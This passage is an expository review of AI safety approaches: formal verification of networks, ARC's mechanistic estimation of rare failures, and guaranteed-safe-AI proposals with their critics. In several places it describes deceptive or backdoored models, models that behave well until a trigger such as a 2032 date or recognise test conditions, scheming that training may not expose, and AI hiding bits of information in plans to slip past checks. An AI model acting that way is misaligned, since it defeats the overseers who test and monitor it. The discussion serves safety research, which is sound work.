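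Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, also worked on GPT-2, but one layer at a time because their verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model".

Frontier models are far larger. Their developers mostly keep the sizes secret, but GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, about 1,400 times as many as this version of GPT-2, and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2 had about a trillion in 2025, about 8,000 times as many. Verification time can also grow much faster than model size. When Zhang and colleagues moved to a version of GPT-2 nearly three times as large, the time needed to check even a single early layer rose from about 22 seconds per sample to about 45 minutes.

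Part of the problem is memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin stored a network's weights across two graphics processors, which cut peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks and left the bounds unchanged. Splitting the calculation too roughly halved the memory, but forced them to use simple interval bounds in places. This changed the final bounds by about 5 on a four-layer network and by more than 700 on a six-layer one. Some researchers have given up on proofs for large networks and instead try to estimate how often the networks fail.

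Verifiers can have bugs too. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN gave one incorrect result and the fourth-placed verifier gave 94. When a verifier reports that it has proved a property, it usually doesn't produce a proof that a small trusted program can check, unlike the Rocq proofs that Claude wrote for open-source libraries. Ladner and colleagues say that requiring checkable proofs is a longer-term goal. They also point out that many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while real networks run on rounded numbers, which is the same kind of mismatch that broke Java's binary search.

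### Robustness and deception

Suppose that computers became fast enough to verify a frontier model. Somebody would still have to tell the verifier what to prove. For local robustness this takes one line. If f(x) is the network's answer to input x, and δ is the largest change allowed in any input number, then

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ δ.

The double bars stand for the largest difference between matching numbers in x and x′. A computer can evaluate everything in this formula without knowing what a picture shows. A network that labels every picture "cat" is therefore perfectly robust. The property is useful for pictures because people already know that an invisible change to the pixels can't turn a cat into a dog.

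Robustness is harder to specify for text, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. When Ladner and Althoff replaced a single word with a dictionary synonym, GPT-2's predicted next token changed 21% of the time. Some of these changes may be reasonable, since synonyms rarely mean exactly the same thing. Someone would have to decide which changes are faults before there was a property to prove.

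The property "does not deceive its user" is much harder to write down. Suppose an assistant tells a driver that a bridge is open. Whether this is deceptive depends on whether the bridge is open, what information the model had, and what the driver will conclude, none of which can be determined from the words of the answer. The property would also have to cover every conversation anyone might have with the assistant, a much larger set of inputs than a small region around one picture.

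One could train a second network to score answers for deceptiveness, then try to prove the exact property that the assistant's answers always score low. But the proof's value would depend on how accurately the second network scores deception. Verifying that accuracy would again require an exact definition of deception, which a faster verifier wouldn't provide.

### Narrower claims and networks built for proof

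Supporters of verification can reply that a proof can be useful without covering everything. Some of the strongest properties in the 2026 competition concern small networks that control machines. One set of problems requires a proof that a safety condition holds for every state in a bounded range, not just near a few sample points. The networks in this set have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Another set concerns the stability of a drone controller. There, a small neural network trained to approximate the drone's physics is used to model its motion, so a proof applies to a real drone only to the extent that the approximation is accurate.

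Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify. One group of networks in the competition classifies small photographs into ten categories. A network trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255 of the colour range classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove it both correct and robust on 66%. With changes of up to 8/255, those figures dropped to 57.2% and 35.5%. Ordinary networks classify well over 95% of these images correctly, and few companies would accept such a large loss of accuracy in a general-purpose model.

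The trade-off may be less severe for smaller components. Ladner and Althoff retrained a simplified network that researchers use to interpret one layer of GPT-2. The largest error their verifier couldn't rule out fell by about 90%, and the network also became easier to interpret.

Another option is to check the network's outputs while it runs. *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026), a review of 46 studies, lists this approach, called runtime verification, among eight families of methods. If a drone's controller issues a command that would take it above a height limit, a monitor can block the command and substitute a safe one. The monitor checks one output at a time, so the network's size doesn't matter. However, it needs an exact rule to apply and a safe action to take when the network breaks that rule.

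One benchmark in the competition tries to apply these ideas to chatbots. Ladner and colleagues mention European legislation that requires chatbots to disclose that they aren't human when someone asks. One of the benchmark's networks, with only about 4,000 parameters, recognises this kind of question. Its designers took many versions of each question, used a language model to turn each version into a list of 30 numbers, and found the smallest box that contained them all. A verifier then tries to prove that the network recognises every point in the box. The proof doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers, or wordings that fall outside every box. But when the small network recognises the question, the chatbot's developers could have the chatbot give a fixed, truthful reply without using the large model. This works because the developers know the honest answer in advance, which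 they don't for most questions people ask a chatbot.

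## Estimating rare failures from a network's structure

Verifiers can't yet prove much about large networks, so researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) are trying for something weaker than proof. They want to estimate, from a network's weights, how often it will do something terrible. That frequency has an exact definition, but the estimate may rely on plausible assumptions that nobody has proved.

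Suppose a program reads thirty bits and causes a disaster only when all of them are 1. If the bits are independent and each is as likely to be 0 as 1, the probability of disaster is (1/2)³⁰, or about one in a billion. Anyone who can read the program can calculate this directly, but someone who can only run it on random inputs has to estimate it by counting disasters. After N runs, the typical error of that estimate, as a fraction of the true probability p, is about 1/√(Np). A typical error of 10% therefore requires 100/p runs, or roughly 100 billion.

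A popular model could easily answer a billion questions a day, so a one-in-a-billion failure would happen about once a day. Failures can also become more common after testing. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives the example of jailbreaks, where attackers search for the rare inputs that make a model misbehave. A model might also wait for some sign that testing is over, like the one described in *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025), which behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Ten thousand tests without a failure would provide no evidence about that model's later behaviour. Even for ordinary failures, they would give 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000.

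### Heuristic explanations

ARC's approach borrows from number theory, where mathematicians often have good reason to believe something before they can prove it. Twin primes, for example, are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Near a million, about one number in 14 is prime. If the primality of n and of n + 2 were independent, both would be prime for about one n in 190. They aren't quite independent, because when n is odd, n + 2 is odd too. Correcting for this, and for similar effects of divisibility by 3, 5 and the other primes, gives about one in 145, which agrees closely with real counts.

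ARC calls an argument of this kind a heuristic explanation. The estimate starts from the assumption that things are independent and is corrected when someone points out a connection. ARC's central hope, the no-coincidence principle, is that every surprising result of a calculation has a fairly short explanation of this sort. For a neural network, a "short" explanation could still be as long as the list of weights. *Competing with sampling*, a 2025 ARC post, predicts that such explanations will be as unreadable to people as the networks themselves. An algorithm would use the explanation to compute the estimate.

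The result is a mechanistic estimate, which comes from the network's internal structure instead of sampled outputs. ARC has no exact definition of "mechanistic", but in a June 2026 account of its research it gives a working rule of never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

This rule can produce odd-looking estimates. Suppose we want to know what share of the numbers up to 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors, and 60 of the 100 we check do. A pollster would estimate 60%. A mechanistic estimator that starts from an even split, and treats the numbers as independent absent a reason to link them, would count the 100 results and still assume half for the rest, giving about 50.000001%. The mechanistic estimate is right here, since the true share is very close to half. ARC noted in June that the independence assumption was unproved but would follow from the Riemann hypothesis,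 which Alpöge and Claude have since proved, as Snider reports.

The same rule can also produce very inaccurate estimates. If a network outputs 1 on every input, an estimator that starts with a guess of 0 and checks 100 inputs will still estimate almost 0. ARC accepts this because it expects any network this regular to have a short explanation, and the estimator isn't meant to work without one.

### The matching sampling principle

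Random sampling ignores a network's structure. ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that an algorithm using this structure can always do at least as well with the same amount of computing.

To state it, let M be a network with weights θ that takes a question c and a random input x and outputs a number. The principle holds that for every network design there is an estimator G, and for every choice of weights there is an explanation π, with a length at most proportional to the number of weights. For every error tolerance ε, G must take no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network, it must be mechanistic, and its error must satisfy

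E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x(M(c, x))].

E and Var are the average and variance over the variable written beside them. The right-hand side is the average squared error that 1/ε² random samples would give.

The question c keeps π from containing just the answer, as it could if there were only one quantity to estimate. When c is chosen at random after π is fixed, and there are far more possible questions than π has room to answer, π has to describe the network.

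The claim so far is only that a good explanation exists. A version that ARC calls "train and explain" also requires an algorithm that tracks the training and produces the explanation, using about as much compute as the training itself. ARC thinks doubling the compute would be "a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe".

For rare failures, though, an estimator can match sampling's accuracy and still be useless. Suppose a failure has probability p = 10⁻⁹ and we draw N = 10,000 samples. The average squared error of sampling is about p/N, or 10⁻¹³. An estimator that always returns zero has a squared error of only p², or 10⁻¹⁸. ARC is also relying on the expectation that an estimator able to match sampling on every possible network will do much better than sampling on trained ones, because trained networks have so much structure. That is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the principle.

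### Rare words from small transformers

Wu and Hilton tested several estimation methods on three small transformer language models, with one, two and four layers. They generated eight kinds of random text, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of Python, and asked how often a model's top prediction for the next token would be a particular unlikely token. To get true answers, they ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of text. They chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each method only about 65,000 runs.

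Importance sampling did best. It makes the rare event more common, then corrects the estimate for that change. In the thirty-bit example, we could set each bit to 1 with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5. All thirty would then be 1 about 4% of the time, and multiplying that by (0.5/0.9)³⁰ recovers the original probability of about one in a billion.

Importance sampling doesn't work if nobody can find inputs that trigger the failure. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, which is a scrambled 256-bit digest. Finding an input that produces a chosen digest is infeasible, but anyone can estimate the digest's probability as one in 2²⁵⁶ by treating the output as random. If a model's trigger for misbehaving were equally well hidden, searching for it would also fail.

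Wu and Hilton therefore also tried a method that doesn't require finding the failure. They recorded the model's activations (the numbers its units compute) just before the final prediction, and split each list of activations into two parts that were uncorrelated across the samples. Treating the two parts as independent, they paired every first part with every second part, which turned 65,000 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. This method did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling.

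One reason is that uncorrelated things may still depend on each other. If x is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, then x and x² have zero correlation, although x completely determines x². Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that in these transformers the false assumption of independence led mostly to overestimates. Their own method reaches the rare event in stages, much as a one-in-a-billion event might be split into nine successive one-in-ten steps. When the scoring penalized over- and underestimates about equally, their method beat the pairing method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When the scoring penalized underestimates much more heavily, as anyone worried about catastrophes would probably prefer, the pairing method could do better because its errors were mostly overestimates.

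Both methods start from sampled activations, so neither is mechanistic by ARC's rule.

### Networks with random weights

ARC's strongest result concerns untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. They drew the weights at random and estimated the network's average output when the inputs follow a bell curve.

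Their algorithm describes the activations in each layer by summary numbers called cumulants, without running any inputs through the network. The simplest cumulants are averages, variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure departures from a bell curve. The algorithm starts with the cumulants of the inputs, which are known exactly, and uses the weights to estimate those of the first layer, then the second, and so on to the output. Tracking more cumulants gives a better estimate but takes longer.

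The researchers proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough error ε, the algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², where n is the number of units in a layer, while sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². In experiments with 256 units per layer, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient with four. With eight, they became less efficient than sampling once they tracked the highest-order cumulants. The proof covers only networks whose units apply polynomial functions, whereas the main experiments used ReLUs. The researchers think they could extend the proof.

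The method did particularly well on rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, it estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a typical error under 30%. That many samples would almost always miss such rare events. The method remained more accurate than the alternatives, including always guessing zero, for probabilities down to around two in 100 million.

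Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a larger random one. They adjusted the small network's weights to lower the estimated error, without showing it any examples. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suspect it was less efficient because their guarantees apply to random weights, and the weights are no longer random once training has begun. ARC and AIcrowd, which runs machine-learning contests, have since launched the White-Box Estimation Challenge to find better estimation algorithms for random MLPs.

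### What training changes

In a wide random network, two units in the same layer are usually almost independent, so an algorithm can ignore most of the dependencies between units. Training creates dependencies because they are useful. For example, suppose x is equally likely to be positive or negative. The two units from the verification example, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), are then each on half the time. If they were independent, both would be on for a quarter of inputs, but they are never on together.

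Mistakes like this can ruin an estimate of a rare event. ARC imagines a catastrophe that requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If they are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸, and about three million samples are enough to estimate this, whereas direct sampling would need a billion billion. But if the second and third conditions hold whenever the first does, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. The conditions could well be linked like this in a model that was waiting for a chance to misbehave.

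A heuristic estimator outputs a number even when it assumes independence without proof, whereas a proof assistant would reject such an argument. Wu and Hilton could check their estimates because their models were small enough to run billions of times. Nobody can check an estimated probability of 10⁻¹⁸ that way, so we would have to judge it by how accurate the method has been on more common events.

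In 2025 ARC made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the second set of weights. It also spent a long time studying tiny networks trained in the ordinary way. Its *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of these networks, which have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The ones it has studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

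| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Best mechanistic estimate of the accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Far more efficient than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | About as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | None that matches sampling |

The 10-parameter network in effect multiplies each of its two inputs by a coefficient and compares the results. It would never make a mistake if the coefficients were equal. In the cases that matter, they differ by about one part in 2,048, so the network makes mistakes only when its inputs are nearly equal. A short calculation gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

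The 432-parameter network was much harder. ARC's researchers worked out roughly what 5 of its 16 hidden units do, including one that tracks the largest number so far. They used the idea to build a network by hand that reached 99% accuracy, but they couldn't turn their partial understanding into a good estimate of the trained network's accuracy. ARC would consider matching sampling on this network "a major research breakthrough".

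Moonshot's Kimi K2 has over two billion times as many parameters as the 432-parameter network. ARC doesn't intend to take large models apart by hand, so this ratio exaggerates the difficulty somewhat. No algorithm works reliably on the 432-parameter network yet, but one that did might also work on much bigger networks.

### From an estimate to a safer model

In ARC's June 2026 account, one of its researchers gives a personal view of how all this could produce an aligned model. The plan begins with recording structure as it appears during the model's training, because looking only at the finished weights might not be enough. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its outputs. If a model's weights were like that, analysing them would be hopeless, but someone who had watched them develop could still have a record of the structure.

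It isn't clear what the record should look like. ARC's best guess is some form of compression. For instance, the rules of a few board games, a learning algorithm and a random seed together determine every weight of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system. That description is very short but takes an enormous amount of computing to unpack, so a useful record might add longer programs that run faster. According to the account, ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

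The estimator then takes the record as its explanation. It also needs a description of the inputs the model will receive. Nobody can deduce from a model's weights how often people ask for help with homework, so ARC would learn this description from data. ARC is willing to rely on samples here because the world, unlike the model, hasn't gone through training that rewards looking good to us. ARC has spent little time on this step but now sees it as a series of well-defined technical problems.

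Estimating the risk also requires a way to decide which outputs count as catastrophic. *Competing with sampling* suggests using a group of AI models that investigate each output carefully. These models could be too slow to use in every conversation and still serve their purpose, because they only need to give the estimator a definite function to work on. The June account calls the broader question of what to align a model to the most neglected part of the agenda.

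Finally, developers would train the model to lower its estimated probability of catastrophe. The model could then learn to avoid a disaster that had never happened in training or testing. But training against an estimate favours any change that lowers it, including changes that leave the model just as dangerous and only make the estimate wrong, an example of Goodhart's law. The estimator therefore has to stay accurate even though training pushes the weights towards any values where it underestimates the risk. Wu and colleagues proved something much easier, that their estimates are accurate on average over random weights.

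The account also lists an optional tool for detecting when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons. The author can't say how the tool would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can.

### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi left ARC in January 2025 because he had become very sceptical of the plan. ARC recommends his criticisms to its readers. He doubts the no-coincidence principle even in mathematics. His most worrying example is the Hadamard conjecture, which says that square grids of 1s and −1s with mutually perpendicular rows exist in every size divisible by four. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected the conjecture to be true, but he and his colleagues couldn't find a simple reason why it should be.

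His biggest fear is about facts that have no explanation inside the model. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because its training data did, and nothing in the weights explains why a man of that name became president. An explanation of the model has to include this as a brute fact. It is unclear what would then prevent it from treating "the model behaves well when asked to" as another brute fact, which would defeat the purpose. The search could also waste effort on explanations that the model itself doesn't use. For example, it might rediscover gravity when the model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth but has never connected the two.

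Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026, has answered that ARC's position is now clearer and bolder. ARC accepts brute facts only about the data, so everything the model computes needs an explanation, including how much a chess program's chances fall when it loses its queen. ARC also prefers simple facts, whereas "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model. No one would have to choose which behaviours to explain, because a single explanation, about as large as the model, would cover everything the model had learned. The estimator would compute unimportant details.

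This reply resolves much of the vagueness, but it enlarges the task because ARC now has to account for all of a model's learned structure. It can't yet do that for a model with 432 parameters. Christiano also grants that separating facts about the data from facts about the model's computation will take substantial work.

Matolcsi also asks why a search would find the right explanation. Any search needs a prior, a preference for some explanations over others before seeing the evidence. In ordinary training, a preference for simple patterns that predict well is enough to produce a capable model. But a model that schemes against its developers may perform just as well in training as an honest one, so an explanation of its performance could omit the scheming. Matolcsi can't see what prior would reliably expose the scheming without also including every other irrelevant detail. ARC hopes the search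 for explanations can run parallel to training, so that whatever training builds from simpler parts, the explanation must build from simpler parts too. If that worked, the explanation would have to account for any deception. So far this is an intuition, unsupported by any theorem or experiment.

Specifying the catastrophe and the inputs raises further problems. The plan may depend on a weaker, trusted model that judges a stronger one by thinking for much longer, and Matolcsi wonders whether the weaker model would stay trustworthy during long debates with copies of itself. He also doubts that anyone could estimate how often a chatbot, given ten random words, will end a long reply with a death threat, since a story can reach that ending in so many ways.

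Christiano describes an even harder case, in which a model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers published as a challenge. The testers don't know the factors, so any input distribution they specify will almost never produce them. Even a perfect estimate of the risk would be so close to zero that training against it would hardly affect the model. ARC acknowledges the problem and expects to need a more sophisticated method. Matolcsi knew of no proposed solution when he wrote.

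### Christiano's bets

Christiano sees ARC's work as a backup in case existing alignment and control methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He puts the chance of that at 20–30%.

The plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that everything a computer program does has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour, and he gives this less than even odds. His evidence comes from the history of mathematics, in which people found and explained thousands of patterns by hand. Training now finds far more complicated patterns automatically, so perhaps a similar process could explain them automatically. The analogy is encouraging but not very strong, because mathematicians tend to work on patterns they have some hope of understanding, while training keeps whatever improves the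 model's score.

Some prominent mathematicians share the general hope. In a TIME essay, *We Don’t Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help*, the Fields Medalist Tsimerman (2026) calls mathematics critical to understanding a technology's foundations "in a precise, reproducible, and rigorous way". One could agree and still doubt that anyone will find explanations for trillion-parameter models in time.

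Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete, while Matolcsi puts the chance close to zero. Christiano also thinks that if the plan is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within six to twelve months of his return. A method that matched sampling on the 432-parameter network would be early evidence for Christiano's higher estimate.

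## Guaranteed safe AI and Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

ARC wants to estimate a model's risk from its weights. Another group of researchers would mostly check what the model proposes to do instead. Under their scheme, a powerful AI system may design a drug or write a schedule for a power grid, but nobody acts on the result until a separate program has shown that doing so would be safe enough. That program needs a mathematical description of whatever the action will affect, and most of the dispute about the scheme is over whether people can write one.

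Dalrymple and colleagues named this approach guaranteed safe AI in a 2024 paper. Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI, and Clark Barrett, who helped create Reluplex.

### World model, specification and verifier

A guaranteed safe system has three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks whether the AI system meets the specification, assuming the world behaves as the model describes.

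Reluplex could prove properties of a collision-avoidance network's advice, but not that two aircraft following it would miss each other. With a world model, in this case a model of how aircraft fly, a verifier could in principle check whether they would collide.

The paper's definition sets three conditions:

1. The specification expresses how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation.
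2. The verifier gives a quantitative guarantee that the AI system meets the specification, relative to the world model. This can be a proof, an upper limit on the probability of failure, or a calculation that is certain to approach the right answer if it runs for long enough.
3. The world model covers every future effect of the system and its environment that matters to the specification, and overestimates the possibilities where it can.

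Condition 2 is looser than it sounds, because a calculation that will eventually be right may be badly wrong today. The authors seem aware of this, since they grade verifiers from 0 (no guarantee) to 10 (a proof short enough for people to read) and say that strong guarantees need at least level 8, at which one knows after a finite time how much remains unchecked.

Condition 3 is the most demanding. The paper also grades world models, from black-box simulators trained on data to models proved to follow from the laws of physics. A single system can use different grades, such as a strict model of its own sensors and a much rougher one of the people around it.

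### Screening DNA orders

The paper sketches eight applications, from translating computer code to stabilising the climate. Critics attack the one on DNA synthesis most. Laboratories can order DNA, or make it on a benchtop machine, by typing in a sequence. Nearly all the sequences are harmless, but some could help someone build a dangerous virus, so in this application an AI system would decide which ones to allow.

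People first write the specification. The system must reject sequences that could be used to make pathogens, toxic chemicals or other harmful substances, and accept those that are good for human health. Suppose they put a number on the first half, and allow a sequence only if the probability that it enables serious harm is below one in a million. (The paper leaves the number open.)

The next component is the world model, which relates the structure of molecules to disease. Because biology is uncertain, the model may only give a range for the risk from a given sequence.

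A "bioengineering agent" then studies each order and tries to show that the top of the range is below the limit. If it shows that the risk from order A is at most one in ten million, the verifier checks the argument and the machine makes the DNA. For order B, the agent can only show that the risk is at most one in a thousand. The machine refuses order B, even though it may be harmless, because the agent hasn't shown that its risk is below the limit.

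A machine that refuses every order it can't show to be safe protects people even if its world model is vague. But with a vague model it will also refuse orders for a lot of useful medicine, and so do poorly on the other half of the specification. In the extreme case it would refuse every order, which would keep people safe but make the machine useless.

### Why testing isn't enough

Dalrymple and colleagues agree that testing finds real faults, but argue that a clean test proves little. They imagine a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in, and conclude that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. That is a bit generous, because a car that fails once per million miles on average would still have a clean run about 37% of the time. The conclusion also holds only while conditions stay the same. If other drivers get used to these cars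 and start cutting in front of them, the old figure may no longer apply.

Sometimes an adversary changes the conditions on purpose, for example by searching for inputs that the testers missed. Someone who controls the training could plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing its trigger. A model could also recognise the test environment and behave well only there. Since powerful AI will itself change the world it works in, the authors think we should assume that future inputs will differ from the tested ones.

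This is a good argument that tests alone can't give strong guarantees against a capable adversary, but it doesn't yet show that a world model can. If nobody thinks to include the impatient drivers in the model, the proof will go out of date along with the tests. The authors answer that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so other people can challenge them and a monitor can check for signs that they are false while the system runs. If the monitor detects something the model ruled out, it can switch to a simpler backup.

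### Defining harm

Many of the specifications people want would mention harm, so somebody has to define it. Joseph Halpern, another of the paper's authors, has worked on this with Sander Beckers and Hana Chockler. Roughly, their definition says that an action harms you if it causes an outcome o, where another action would have led to o′, and

u(o) < d and u(o) < u(o′).

Here u measures how good an outcome is for you, and d is a default level.

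The default is needed because comparing outcomes isn't enough to identify harm. You would be better off if a stranger gave you £100, but a stranger who walks past without doing so hasn't harmed you. Suppose the default is what you already had, with a utility of 0. If the stranger walks past, u(o) = 0, which isn't below the default, so there is no harm. If the stranger steals £100, u(o) = −100 and both conditions hold.

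Suppose a care robot fails to bring a patient's medicine. The robot has done no harm if the default is the patient's life without a robot, since nobody would have brought the medicine anyway, but it has done harm if the default is the care the patient had reason to expect. The mathematics works equally well with either default, so people have to choose one, and a verifier can't detect a bad choice.

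Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several specifications at once, or settling for a definition that fits one setting. For automated medical research, that definition could be a limit on how dangerous a resulting molecule may be.

### Tegmark and Omohundro's stronger claims

Tegmark and Omohundro, who helped write the paper, had promised much more a year earlier in *Provably safe systems* (2023). It calls proof the only path to artificial general intelligence that people can be sure of controlling. They argue that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible. They conclude that anyone who wants an AI system that never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons should impose those requirements and never run a version that doesn't provably meet them.

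Hardware would enforce this, because powerful chips would run only programs that carry a machine-checkable proof that they follow certain rules. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of terrorists who use AI to design a virus, order its DNA and spread it by drone. The design program, the chips it runs on, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the plot would fail at every stage. They also expect that most of the powerful programs people deploy won't be neural networks. AI would discover useful algorithms and then rewrite them as ordinary code that is easier to verify. In his December talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) describes the goal as making harm impossible according to the laws of physics.

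The premise is true, but it doesn't support so strong a conclusion. A proof shows that something is impossible in a model, but an attack such as Rowhammer works through physical effects that the model left out.

Omohundro has also argued, citing Gödel's completeness theorem, that if a system is safe, a proof of its safety must exist. Under that theorem, a statement can be proved from a set of axioms if it is true in every structure that satisfies them. But a real machine may be safe because of a fact missing from the axioms, in which case a proof need not exist.

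### The Mars lander and the bridge

Andrew Dickson criticised both papers in 2024. His best example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool called PropCheck to establish that no bug would make the lander's software fail. This didn't prove that the rover would land, because a transistor could have broken or the descent could have gone wrong for reasons unrelated to the code. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the chance of failure from 50% to about 40%.

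More generally, he argues that proofs apply to symbols and rules, and that people don't have a complete set of usable rules for physics, chemistry or biology. Companies have spent heavily on self-driving cars and use formal methods on parts of them, yet no car comes with a proof that it won't crash.

Omohundro replied that engineers already handle the physical world well. They design bridges using equations, tables of material properties and design rules, and the bridges rarely fall down. People could write those rules in Lean. An AI system would then supply a proof that its bridge design follows the rules, and anyone could check the proof without trusting the system.

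That would be useful, but it only partly answers Dickson. The proof would show that the bridge follows the rules, but we know that such bridges stay up from experience with designers who wanted them to. A designer who wanted a collapse could look for a bridge that satisfies every rule and still falls down, which is another example of Goodhart's law. Omohundro agrees that today's engineering practice probably wouldn't survive a powerful adversary, and wants proofs that cover every attack open to a specified class of adversaries, though someone would have to specify that class.

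He brought up the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, which collapsed in 2024 after a container ship lost power and hit it. Proving that the ship would keep its power is hopeless at the level of basic physics and trivial on a circuit diagram, where power sources don't fail. An engineer has to choose a level of detail between the two and list the failures that might happen, and the proof covers only the failures on that list. Omohundro accepts that nobody can prevent every physical failure, but he says engineers can put accurate limits on the probability of failure and contain the damage.

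This is much more modest than "impossible", and some of the disagreement comes from treating the two papers as one. Martinez Suñe objected that it was unfair to say supporters promise a 0% failure rate, since the 2024 paper lets the specification include probabilities. The objection holds for the 2024 paper, but Dickson's description fits the 2023 paper fairly well.

Dickson also answered that a failure rate has to be very close to zero to be much use against attackers. Suppose the DNA screener wrongly approves 1% of dangerous designs, and an attacker can submit 300 variants. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

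### Bounds instead of predictions

Dickson also thinks that the worst threats are too complicated to model. He says that predicting what a new virus would do would require simulating it in a whole human body over several years. A leading simulation from 2022 covered one very simple cell, with 2 billion atoms, for 20 minutes of simulated time. A human body has around 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also require data on the body's starting state, and in 2024 researchers at Google had mapped only about a millionth of a human brain, which took 1.4 petabytes of data.

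One of the 2024 paper's co-authors later replied to Dickson and other critics, arguing mainly that these numbers matter only for exact predictions. For safety, the co-author argued, the estimated range of outcomes can be too wide, as long as it always includes what actually happens.

Omohundro's example of this is a weight on a spring. If its mass is m, its speed v, its distance from rest x and the spring's stiffness k, then its energy is

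E = ½mv² + ½kx².

Without an outside push the energy can't grow, and neither term can be negative, so x can never exceed √(2E/k). With a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre and at most 1 joule of energy, the weight will never be more than 10 centimetres from its rest position. We can prove this without knowing the mass or starting position, and without running a simulation.

People's behaviour doesn't follow such simple equations, but a similar method can work for them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a world model could include everything a person might do, without predicting which of those things they will do. Suppose a delivery robot takes two seconds to stop and a pedestrian can move at up to 3 metres per second. In two seconds, the pedestrian could be anywhere within 6 metres of their starting point. If the robot's stopping path stays outside that circle, it can stop without hitting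 the pedestrian, whichever way they move.

The co-author applies the idea to viruses. A virus has to enter a cell to infect someone, so one could model every pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells, within a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. If no pair lets the virus in, it can't infect anyone. This would be vastly easier than simulating a body, but it would also rule out some helpful gene therapies. The co-author admits that the wider plan, which includes preparing antibodies against each potentially dangerous protein, is too hard for current capabilities. Even if it worked, it would address only one route to harm, since the paper's specification also mentions toxic chemicals, which harm people without infecting them.

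Omohundro would accept a simpler safeguard. A synthesiser would make only sequences that a regulator had cryptographically signed, and its hardware would erase its secret keys if anyone tampered with it. The proof would then involve no biology. Dickson asks how a buyer could know that the machine is the one the proof describes, with no hidden backdoor or manufacturing defect, and the answer has to be more cryptography and more trustworthy hardware. The safeguard still looks sensible and achievable, but it leaves the regulator to decide whether an unfamiliar sequence is safe, a judgement that was supposed to come from the world model.

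Guarantees also don't have to reach far into the future. The co-author describes a design in which an advanced AI system is in control, with a simple, trusted controller as backup. At each step the verifier checks only that the simple controller could still return the system to safety a couple of steps from now. If it couldn't, the simple controller takes over at once. For a drone, the simple controller might just land. It is hard to think of an equivalent fallback for an AI adviser that has already persuaded someone.

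An AI system could also hide a message in a plan that passes every check. If a task has 1,024 acceptable answers, the choice between them can carry 10 bits of hidden information. The co-author proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The system can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. But very few real tasks have a single correct answer, and the fallback of limiting the system's freedom to choose would still let some information through.

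The approach works when a generous overestimate of what could happen still leaves room to act. The pedestrian method would force a chatbot to stay silent, because a reader might do anything in response and so no reply is provably safe. The co-author doesn't recommend the approach for chatbots, because language is too open-ended to specify safety for. It suits power grids, supply chains and other areas where the science is solid and chaos doesn't dominate. That is a fair description of where it could succeed, but it excludes the AI systems that most people use.

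### Has the problem only moved?

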